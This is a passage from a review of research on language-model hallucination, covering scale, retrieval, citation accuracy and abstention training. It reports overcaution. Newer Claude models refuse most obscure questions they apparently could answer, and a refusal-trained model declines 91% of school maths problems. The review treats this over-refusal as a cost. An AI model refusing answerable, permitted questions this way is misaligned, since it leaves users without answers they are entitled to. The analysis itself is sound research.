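In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found that such classifiers barely transfer between subjects. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that hallucination isn't a single mechanism. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the subjects don't test factual recall. A model can misjudge the tone of a financial statement or miss a flaw in code without hallucinating in the usual sense, so it isn't surprising that a signal learned from trivia fails there.

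*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) looked for signs of truthfulness in models' internal activity. Some signs found on one task also worked on others, but mostly no better than the probabilities a model assigned to its own output. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. Ferrando and colleagues likewise found a pattern linked to uncertainty, separate from their patterns for familiar names, that predicted errors with a score of 0.73 on the same scale.

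The evidence suggests that different kinds of hallucination partly share a warning signal, at least for short factual questions. Such a signal would help detect errors, but it wouldn't show that they have a single cause or remedy.

### Do the failures move together?

If hallucination is one problem, models prone to one kind should be prone to the others, and training against one kind should reduce the rest. Neither has to be true if hallucination is several problems.

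Queen and Zou's different verdicts on invented citations and invented package names show that some hallucination rates have moved separately. This is weak evidence for separate causes, because developers may have worked harder on citations, and two effects of one cause can decline at different speeds. Rates that fell together would also be weak evidence for a single cause, because developers change many things at once in each new model.

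Comparing many models on the same questions would help more. Alansari and Luqman had people label the answers of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions for both factual and faithfulness hallucinations. But they chose many of the questions because models had already hallucinated on them, which could distort any correlation between the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues tried an instruction that invited models to reply "I don't know". The share of errors they classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. Under their labelling rules, an error counts as a semantic illusion if any version of the question gets a right answer, however often the model abstains on the others, so adding an instruction could not have lowered that share. The unchanged share is therefore not evidence that the instruction fails on semantic illusions.

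The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that remedies can fail to transfer, since adding missing facts made models worse on facts they already had. The best evidence against this view is that Gao and colleagues changed four behaviours by adjusting one set of neurons. But they adjusted models that were already trained, and one of the four behaviours was compliance with harmful requests, which isn't hallucination.

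None of these studies trained a model against one kind of hallucination and then measured all the others. Researchers could do this by training copies of an open model, each against a single failure such as accepting false premises, and testing every copy on new examples of all six. They would also have to count right answers and abstentions, because a copy that had merely learned to refuse more would seem to improve at everything. If each copy improved only on its own failure, developers would need a separate remedy for each. If training against false premises also reduced errors about obscure facts and supplied documents, without losing many right answers, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

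## Does scale reduce hallucination?

A larger model could hallucinate less because it has learned more facts, or because it can better identify which facts it lacks and abstain instead of answering wrongly. There is strong evidence that models with more parameters learn more facts, but much weaker evidence that they are better at identifying what they lack, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

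### More facts

Researchers had linked model size to factual recall by 2020. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested the same relationship on newer and more varied models.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy one is what the capital of Norway is, and one of the hardest is what the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into (the Soyana). Reasoning can't produce such answers, so a model must have stored them to answer without looking anything up. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share of right answers. On the fitted line, a model with 10 billion parameters gets about 40% right, one with 100 billion gets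 56% and one with a trillion gets 72%.

The method favours large models somewhat. Li sorted the questions by trying them on six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. But the trend also holds across dozens of models that Li did not use to sort the questions. Calderon and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma 3 by a different method.

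Newer open models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, scores for models of the same size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently learned to improve a model's reasoning without making it larger, but not its recall of obscure facts.

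AI agents produced the first version of Li's work in about four days, and nobody reviewed it before Li posted it. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed it in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but the flat trend over time held in every check they ran. Li accepted that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models, and has since removed 89 questions and simplified the scoring. The figures here come from that revision.

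### Who guesses and who refuses

A model's size is a poor guide to whether it will guess or admit that it lacks the answer. On the three hardest tiers, Li found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had conditional hallucination rates of 98–99%, while GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released four months later, had rates of 3–4%. Google's smaller Gemma models had rates of 89–97%, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. GPT-4.1 guessed even though over two-fifths of these questions ask about a computer scientist and invite the model to say so if it doesn't recognize the person.

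Good judgement does not come with size. GPT-4.1 was no more careful than GPT-5 nano, even though it got 77% of all the questions right and nano got 46%. A model's company and generation predict its caution far better than its knowledge does.

Comparing large and small models from the same family removes some of the differences in training. The table below averages Li's results over the seven tiers. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers. It is mostly abstentions, but slightly overstates them because some answers earn half credit.

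| Family | Sizes compared | Right | Wrong | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B → 27B | 20% → 47% | 77% → 53% | 2% → under 1% | 97% → 99% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B → 397B | 44% → 65% | 43% → 22% | 13% → 14% | 78% → 62% |
| gpt-oss | 20B → 120B | 44% → 56% | 50% → 31% | 6% → 13% | 89% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 39% → 52% | 6% → 5% | 55% → 43% | 9% → 10% |
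| GPT-5 | nano → full | 46% → 76% | 4% → 10% | 50% → 14% | 8% → 41% |

Larger models gave more right answers in all five families, but substantially fewer wrong answers only in the three that usually guess. If a model answers every question, each new fact it learns replaces a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 abstains on most of what it doesn't know, so a new fact mostly replaces an "I don't know". A larger Llama is therefore more useful than a smaller one, but it gives almost as many wrong answers.

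The full GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers as nano. (OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but nano is presumably much smaller.) On the hardest tier, nano got 1% right and 7% wrong, while GPT-5 got 17% right and 31% wrong. GPT-5 had more knowledge, but it also attempted many more questions that it got wrong. This doesn't prove that it was worse at judging which questions to attempt, because about a third of its attempts were correct. It may have been more likely to answer when a correct answer was uncertain.

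### Newer models that seem to know less

Some models score lower than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 73% of Li's questions right, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, got 51%. Claude Opus fell from 74% in version 4.6 to 62% in version 4.8. Li attributes most of these drops to refusals, which the scoring counts as not knowing the answer.

On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, answered 15% correctly and got 1% wrong. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, answered 77% correctly and got 8% wrong, though Li describes it as bluffing on the questions it didn't refuse. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave about 62 fewer right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

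Li cautions that nobody can directly confirm that Sonnet 4 still knows those facts. There is indirect evidence from Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 71% in Li's tests with its "thinking" mode on and 56% with it off. The same model can't have learned the extra facts between the two tests, so it must have stored many that it failed to recall, or declined to state, when answering directly. Other apparent losses probably occur because companies give smaller models newer names. For instance, GPT-4o mini scored 55%, below the 62% of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

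More frequent refusals are unlikely to be concealing a gain in knowledge among newer open models. The trend was flat under a scoring rule that favours guessing, and it was also flat in the first version of Li's study, which deducted a point for each wrong answer.

### Recognising the subject but missing the details

Short questions can't show whether a model knows a subject well or only by name. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for 200-word overviews of subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt named three details to include. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children.

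They graded each answer in two steps. If it differed too much from the subject's Wikipedia description, they counted it as a failure to recognise the subject. If it passed, they checked the three details. Among five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 54.75% of attempted answers failed the first step, compared with 11.91% among large proprietary models. The rate of errors in the details was 24.59 percentage points lower for the large models, at about 27% compared with 52%. The large models did better on both steps, but the proportional reduction in errors was much greater for recognising the subject.

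Li's results suggest why. Models are more likely to recognize a subject the more famous it is, but they learn a detail about it only if that detail appears often enough. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions, models recalled names 73% of the time and founding years 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the rates were 30% and 26%.

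However, the grading accounts for part of the gap between the two kinds of error in *KGHaluBench*. It counts omitted details as errors, so not all of these errors are hallucinations. The second step also covers only subjects that a model recognised. Small models presumably recognise the better-known ones, whereas large models also reach the second step on obscure subjects, where details are harder. The published rates may therefore understate how much larger models improve on the same subjects. The automatic grading agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time at the first step and 88% at the second.

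Another problem is that the headline comparison is between small open models and large proprietary ones, which differ in much more than size. Robertson and colleagues' full results allow three comparisons within model families. The middle column below shows their rate of subject failures converted to a share of all prompts, including those the model declined.

| Models | Declined | Wrong about the subject | Details wrong or missing |
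|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 405B | 31% → 38% | 30% → 7% | 52% → 27% |
| gpt-oss, 20B → 120B | 56% → 39% | 22% → 14% | 52% → 42% |
| GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 50% → 10% | 4% → 7% | 28% → 24% |

GPT-5 again made more errors about the subject than the smaller model in its family because it declined far less often. Li's test, which used different questions and graders, gave the same result for this family. The results differ for gpt-oss-20b, which declined 56% of these prompts but at most about a fifth of the questions in any of Li's tiers. How often a model declines evidently depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model.

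Robertson and colleagues also compare two models that barely differ in size and knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described the right subject in 38.8% of their answers. Llama was wrong about the subject in 30% and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined to answer most of the rest and Gemma almost never declined.

### Errors that follow errors

In a long answer, a model that has made one false claim may also build others on it, which earlier researchers called snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that snowballing gets worse as models grow.

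Chakrabarti had open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families write long answers in English, including biographies and descriptions of things that real users had asked chatbots about. Claude split each answer into claims and checked them on the web or against a collection of saved pages. For each model, Chakrabarti estimated how often claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end.

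On one set of open-ended prompts, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was much more reliable than the smallest. Across the whole answer, 75% of its claims were supported, compared with 37% for the smallest model. Both models made unsupported claims at a higher rate as the answer went on. The smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%, a relative increase of 14%, while the largest model's rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. On the other two sets of prompts, however, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter one.

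Chakrabarti reports that this decline within an answer grew by up to 39 times with model size. That figure comes from the biographies, where the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims went from 5.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 230% in the largest. But 90% of the small model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, so its rate could rise by at most 11% before every claim was unsupported. The change in the log-odds of a claim being supported has no such ceiling, and it only doubled. Larger models do seem to deteriorate more over an answer, but the 39-fold figure greatly overstates the difference.

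The evidence for snowballing itself has the same problem. To reduce the effect of topics that a model knew nothing about, Chakrabarti looked at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims:

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
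| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises steadily, but the difference between the two rates grows from 6 points to 20 and then stays at about 21. Beyond the smallest model, the ratio rises mainly because errors after supported claims become rarer. The error rate after an earlier error also falls as models grow, from 80% to 50%.

Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so consecutive errors don't prove that the first caused the second. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while models were writing. A larger model from the same family scored the possible next words. Where the two models disagreed strongly, a program made the smaller model less likely to choose words on which their disagreement was far from its average. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Applying the change only between one false claim and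 the next prevented 21–60% of the second errors.

This is good evidence that errors can propagate, but some of the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit rather than a method ready for use. The study also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off, and no human checked Claude's verdicts, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

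Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning and so serves as a warning of error. It was 28–34% lower on errors that followed an earlier error than on the first one. A model that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to abstain may therefore detect the first false claim in a long answer but miss later ones.

### What would settle it

The evidence best supports the view that hallucination is several problems. Adding parameters mainly fills in missing facts, which lowers the minimum error rate on rare facts for a model that always answers. Whether a model guesses depends much more on how its developer trained it, as we would expect from the argument about incentives. Optimists can fairly say that scale has reduced errors in models that guess, but a tenfold increase in size added only 16 right answers per hundred questions.

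None of the families above provides a clean test of scale, because developers rarely train small and large models in the same way. A developer could run one by training models of perhaps five sizes on the same data, with the same post-training, and counting each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions. The largest should have at least several hundred billion parameters.

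Those counts would show whether larger models make fewer errors, but not whether they have better judgement, because the counts also depend on how readily a model guesses. Researchers would need to measure discrimination separately. For each model, they could choose questions that it gets right half the time when it has to answer, so that extra knowledge isn't mistaken for better judgement, and then test how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If that separation improved steadily with size, it would show that scale improves judgement as well as knowledge. Researchers should also have the same models write long answers and count the absolute number of false claims at each position, to see whether snowballing cancels any of the gain.

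## Does retrieval remove errors or change their kind?

Retrieval lets a model look up facts that it never learned or can't recall, and it works very well on short questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that it can reach 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

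A legal memo or a medical review is harder because it contains dozens of claims, each with its own source, and a model can find a real, relevant source and still misreport it. A reader who checks only that the source exists will miss this grounding failure.

### Where errors enter

Retrieval has roughly six steps, and a different error can enter at each.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
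|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | It searches for the wrong thing, such as the wrong meaning of "MCP" |
| Search | A search engine returns a list of pages | The right page is missing, or a false one ranks highly, like the joke about bees powering computers |
| Selection | The model or other software chooses which results to open | It chooses a weak or outdated source over a better one |
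| Reading | Software passes text from the source to the model | The model gets only a snippet and never sees the passage that matters |
| Writing | The model composes its answer | It adds a detail or overstates a finding |
| Citing | The model attaches a source to each claim | It attaches the wrong source, or gets a real source's details wrong |

If each step went right 97% of the time, independently of the others, about one claim in six would still go wrong somewhere.

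Definitions differ on whether the early errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude cases where the search returns irrelevant documents, because those cases reflect a different ability. The distinction makes no difference to someone misled by the answer, but it should matter to developers, because a better search engine won't stop a model from embellishing what it finds. Search may also be getting harder. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) warns that AI-fabricated studies are appearing in Google Scholar, where a model can find them and present them as established results.

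Deep research agents, such as OpenAI Deep Research, repeat these steps many times. They search, read the results, look for gaps and search again before writing a report of several pages. Some systems divide the work among several models. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planner directs several researchers, each researcher writes a one-page note, and a writer turns the notes into a report. Each note has its own numbered references, so the writer can look up a number in the wrong note's list and cite the wrong source.

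Annotators compare sentences from the finished report with the notes, the plan and a list of web addresses that the researchers verified. They don't open the web pages. This helps isolate the writer's mistakes, but if a researcher misread a page and the writer repeated the note accurately, the sentence would pass.

### Checking cited claims against their sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, to catch grounding failures as well as bad references. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt to the model under test includes an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

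Another model then extracts claims that have a citation attached, and an automatic judge searches for each source and opens the full text, including PDFs. A claim fails unless the judge finds that the source exists as described and fully supports the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and the reference is correct, but the claim fails because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

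Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole response for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. The figures below are the percentage of claims or, for code, of responses that failed. Each arrow goes from a model's figure without web search to its figure with web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |
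| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9% and the open models 76–80%. Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, mostly through large drops in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose in law and Opus's rose in code, but both increases are small enough to be chance.

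Both models date from late 2025, so these figures don't show how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would fail. The test is also strict. In the legal instructions, for example, a partly supported claim counts as unsupported, and one wrong detail, such as a page number, is enough to fail a reference. A claim that fails may still be true, because its source may not mention it. But the test doesn't cover claims without citations, so a model could lower its failure rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

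Two postgraduate students checked the judge's decisions on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those support decisions. The judge is given only about 1,500 words selected from what it retrieves, so it may sometimes miss the supporting passage. Its disagreements with the students are too few to explain failure rates of 30–50%, but they make small differences between models hard to trust.

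### Bad references and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures separately. Subtracting these from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but aren't supported by it. Per 100 cited claims, the results are roughly:

| | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Reference sound, claim unsupported | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28 | 47 | 25 |
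| GPT-5.2, search | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7 | 23 | 70 |

Search cut reference failures by more than three-quarters for both models. It also halved the number of claims where Opus cited a real source that didn't support the claim, but barely changed that number for GPT-5.2. However, because GPT-5.2 cited many more real sources with search, the proportion that failed to support the claim fell from about 66% to 49%.

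Grounding failures were common in both GPT-5.2 and Opus before the models could search, so search didn't create them. Search removed most of the bad references, which left grounding failures as a larger share of a smaller total. They make up 88% of GPT-5.2's remaining failures and 76% of Opus's.

Fan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess its contents. Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, which probably explains much of the gap between them. If so, Opus did better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, and that advantage would be little help to a scientist who needs the original papers. It would also mean that developers could prevent many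 of these errors by letting models open PDFs.

Bad references haven't disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also quotes an earlier test in which the cited pages supported the claims attached to them for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. The paper argues that such tests overstate reliability because they assume the addresses exist. If 13% of addresses were invented and a test dropped them before scoring, 94% support among the rest would mean that only 82% of all citations were sound. This correction would be unnecessary if the test had already counted missing pages as failures.

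These support rates are much higher than HalluHard's, probably because HalluHard has harder questions and stricter grading. A figure for "citation accuracy" can mean very little unless readers know how it was measured. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) adds that working links and on-topic sources can make readers trust claims that the sources don't support.

### What a reader can catch

Search changes the job of checking citations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model writes 100 citations without search and 100 with it.

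| Illustrative figures | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 20 | 2 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 30 | 20 |
| Sound citation | 50 | 78 |

Search cuts invented sources by 90%, from 20 to 2, and unsupported claims by a third, from 30 to 20. A reader who checks only whether each source exists therefore catches 20 of the 50 failures without search, but only 2 of 22 with it. To find the other 20, the reader has to open 98 real sources and look for the passage that supports each claim. The students in Fan and colleagues' study took around ten hours to check their roughly 120 claims, so checking 98 sources would take about a day.

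The reader is still better off with search. With it, someone who checked nothing would accept 22 bad citations out of 100. Without it, someone who removed the invented sources would still accept 30 bad citations out of the remaining 80. The danger is that a quick check catches many of the errors without search but almost none with it, and the working links make the answer look more trustworthy.

### Long conversations and obscure subjects

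Failure rates in HalluHard rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. They fell in programming, where conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, much as Chakrabarti argued about long answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking or search gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later. Opus 4.5 without search repeated only 10 of 256. Some errors do carry over, but the follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the simulated user was prompted to ask specific questions, which require details that models often lack. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up.

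Abstention did less to prevent wrong answers on HalluHard than on short questions. Models abstain much less when a question calls for a long answer. GPT-5 nano gave few wrong answers in Li's closed-book test because it abstained on about half the questions, but on HalluHard it had the highest average hallucination rate of any configuration, 85%, compared with 72% for the full-size GPT-5.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. In art and research, where they could compare the two directly, models hallucinated more about real but obscure things than about invented ones. For example, a question might ask for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, or which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", by an artist who doesn't exist. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented things.

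This fits the experiments on familiar names, in which slight recognition was enough to make a model answer. It also suggests a weakness in systems that let the model decide when to search. The model may search when a subject is unfamiliar but answer from memory when it is only slightly familiar, although a search would help in both cases.

### Legal research since 2024

Law is one of the fields where retrieval has been tested longest. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that commercial legal research tools, which retrieve legal documents before answering, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Fan and colleagues reused 200 questions from that study and added 50 modelled on California bar exams. One question is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be 1,000 miles away.

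On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with web search failed on about a third of their legal claims. This can't be compared with the 2024 Stanford figure to judge progress, because the Stanford figure is a share of answers from specialised products, while HalluHard's is a share of claims from general-purpose models. HalluHard also requires exact page or paragraph references and counts any wrong one as a failure, which makes it hard even for a model that understands the case.

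On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking, released in August 2025, failed on 46.9% of legal claims without search. GPT-5.2-thinking, released four months later, failed on 33.5%. Search did not lower GPT-5.2-thinking's rate further, but a higher reasoning setting cut it to 25.7% without search.

It isn't clear why search helped GPT-5.2 so little on legal questions. The model may already have been able to name the leading cases without search but misdescribed what the courts decided, or it may have failed to open the full judgments. The published breakdown of errors into bad references and unsupported claims covers only research questions, so it doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

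### Medical references

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a more recent study, in cardiology, by Shin, Lee and colleagues. They had three models write 270 literature reviews with web search on, and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

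Only 0.6% of the problem references were pure fabrications, or fewer than one in 500 of all references. In 77% of the problem references, the PubMed identifier was valid but led to a different article. Most of these errors therefore arose when the models cited their sources. A model may have found a suitable paper and attached the wrong identifier, or produced a plausible identifier without checking it.

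Errors in a reference's details, such as its identifier, don't determine whether the paper it names supports the claim. The figures therefore don't establish the problem Yesil Science describes, which is real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them. The difference between topics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.052), so the study doesn't rule out an effect of popularity, although Yesil Science concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones.

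Software can easily find these mistakes. The researchers tested a method in which a language model checks each reference, using 270 references that experts had already judged. It found 60 of the 62 problem references, including every fabrication and every misdirected identifier, and passed 98.6% of the sound ones, which implies about three false alarms. Developers could run such a check before the user sees the answer, so they have little excuse for leaving these errors in finished reviews. However, the test covered only one specialty, and the checker, itself a language model, may do worse in others.

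HalluHard comes closer to testing whether medical sources support the claims. Its questions come from guidelines such as those from NICE, the body that advises the English health service. With search on, 29.2% of Opus 4.5's claims and 48.8% of GPT-5.2's failed. These failures include bad references, but Fan and colleagues report that unsupported content was far more common in every field where they checked citations. The automatic check for wrong identifiers would catch few of these failures, because finding unsupported content requires reading the guideline.

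### When the documents are already there

Supplying the documents removes the first three steps, so any unsupported claim must arise in reading, writing or citing. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* tested newsroom tools this way, and 12 of the 40 responses still contained a hallucination. Loading the right documents into a tool is therefore not enough to make its answers safe for a journalist to print. The test was small, though, and some of the tools have changed since.

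Summarising a single document is simpler still. Vectara, a company that builds retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries add something the document doesn't support. The leading models' scores bunched together, which is a sign of progress on the task but meant the test could no longer show which of them was more faithful. Vectara therefore replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set.

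Zyskind's experiment with unanswered research questions is more recent and used a harder task. GPT-6 Astra could nearly always identify a question as unstudied but seldom stated this plainly. Better search would not have helped much, because the error occurred when Astra wrote the answer.

### What would settle it

For the leading models of late 2025, retrieval removed most bad references and a smaller, less predictable share of unsupported claims. This difference supports the view that hallucination is several problems. The results also count against the prediction by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that a chatbot connected to a database would mainly use it to seem more convincing. Search raised Opus 4.5's sound claims from 16 in 100 to 70. GPT-5.2's results give the prediction some support, since about half of its claims with a real source remained unsupported.

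HalluHard has much of what a decisive test needs, since it compares answers to the same questions with and without search and grades them for both failures. But it gives the full breakdown for only two models and one subject. It also can't show whether a model misreported a document it had read or guessed at the contents of one it couldn't open.

Researchers could find out by adding a third condition that gives the model the full text of the right documents. If unsupported claims then almost disappeared, the remaining problem would be finding and opening sources, and better tools should fix it. If unsupported claims stayed common, developers would have to change how models write. Researchers should also record whether each claim is true, how many claims have no citation, and how often the model abstains.

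To find out whether retrieval removes errors or changes their kind, researchers would need to follow individual claims. They could give a model a fixed list of statements, some true and some false, and ask it to find a source for each or say that it can't. They could do this with and without search, then count the statements for which the model invented a source without search but cited a real source that doesn't support the statement with search.

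## Does abstention training improve judgement or only reduce answers?

A model that cannot recall a fact or find a source for it can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Training models to do this reliably reduces wrong answers, but so would declining questions at random. The training improves judgement only if the model learns to decline the questions it would have got wrong.

Suppose two models would each get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all, and each declines 40. Model A picks its 40 at random. Model B declines 36 questions it would have missed and 4 it would have got right.

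| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Conditional hallucination rate | Abstentions that avoided an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, answering everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 43% | 50% |
| Model B | 46 | 14 | 40 | 32 | 26% | 90% |
| Model A, declining 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 11% | 50% |

Model A cut its wrong answers from 50 to 30 without any judgement. If it declines 80 questions, its conditional hallucination rate is lower than Model B's, but it is nearly useless.

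*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) calls the figure in the last column abstention precision. If a model abstained at random, this figure would equal its ordinary error rate, here 50%, so the two should be compared. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini never to abstain, about 90% of its answers to questions it had previously declined were wrong, compared with about 78% of all its answers. It had therefore been choosing when to abstain better than chance, but by less than one would infer from the 90% alone.

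A model's threshold is how confident it must be before it answers, and its discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Raising the threshold does not change AUROC.

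### Training on refusals

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced an early fine-tuning method. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, developers find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune the model on those questions paired with a refusal such as "I don't know".

*R-Tuning* tested the method on three open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The trained models were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than other models were on all the questions. Skipping hard questions raises any model's average, so this comparison overstates their improvement. Better evidence is that the original models also did well on the questions the trained ones chose, which suggests that the trained models had learned to select questions whose answers they already knew.

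The main drawback of abstention training is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes part of this to conflicting examples. Two questions that the model represents similarly may be labelled differently, one with an answer and the other with "I don't know", and the model learns to refuse both. The labels can also go out of date, because developers set them before training and the model's knowledge changes during it.

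In an extreme case, reported in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on refusals for factual questions and then gave it school mathematics problems. It declined 91% of them and got 2% right, compared with 83% right before the refusal training.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score −1, the model learns nothing from a group containing only those two kinds of reply. With three rewards, "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one.

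Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two small open models on one set of questions and tested them on four. These are the closed-book averages, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| Refusal examples (R-Tuning) | 19.9% / 33.5% / 46.6% | 9.8% / 11.3% / 78.9% |
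| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
| TruthRL, three rewards | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

The two-reward models are the fairest comparison, because they had the same kind of training without any credit for abstaining. Per hundred questions, adding the third reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by about 43 and its right answers by six. It reduced Qwen's wrong answers by about 58 and its right answers by ten. If the two-reward Llama had skipped 48.5% of questions at random, it would have got about 19 right and 33 wrong. TruthRL did much better, with 31 right and 21 wrong, so it did more than reduce the number of answers.

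The Llama model trained with TruthRL gave 11 more right answers per hundred questions than the one trained with R-Tuning, though the two abstained almost equally often. Some of that gap probably comes from knowledge rather than judgement, because fine-tuning Llama on reference answers alone, without refusals, cut its right answers from 32% to 25%.

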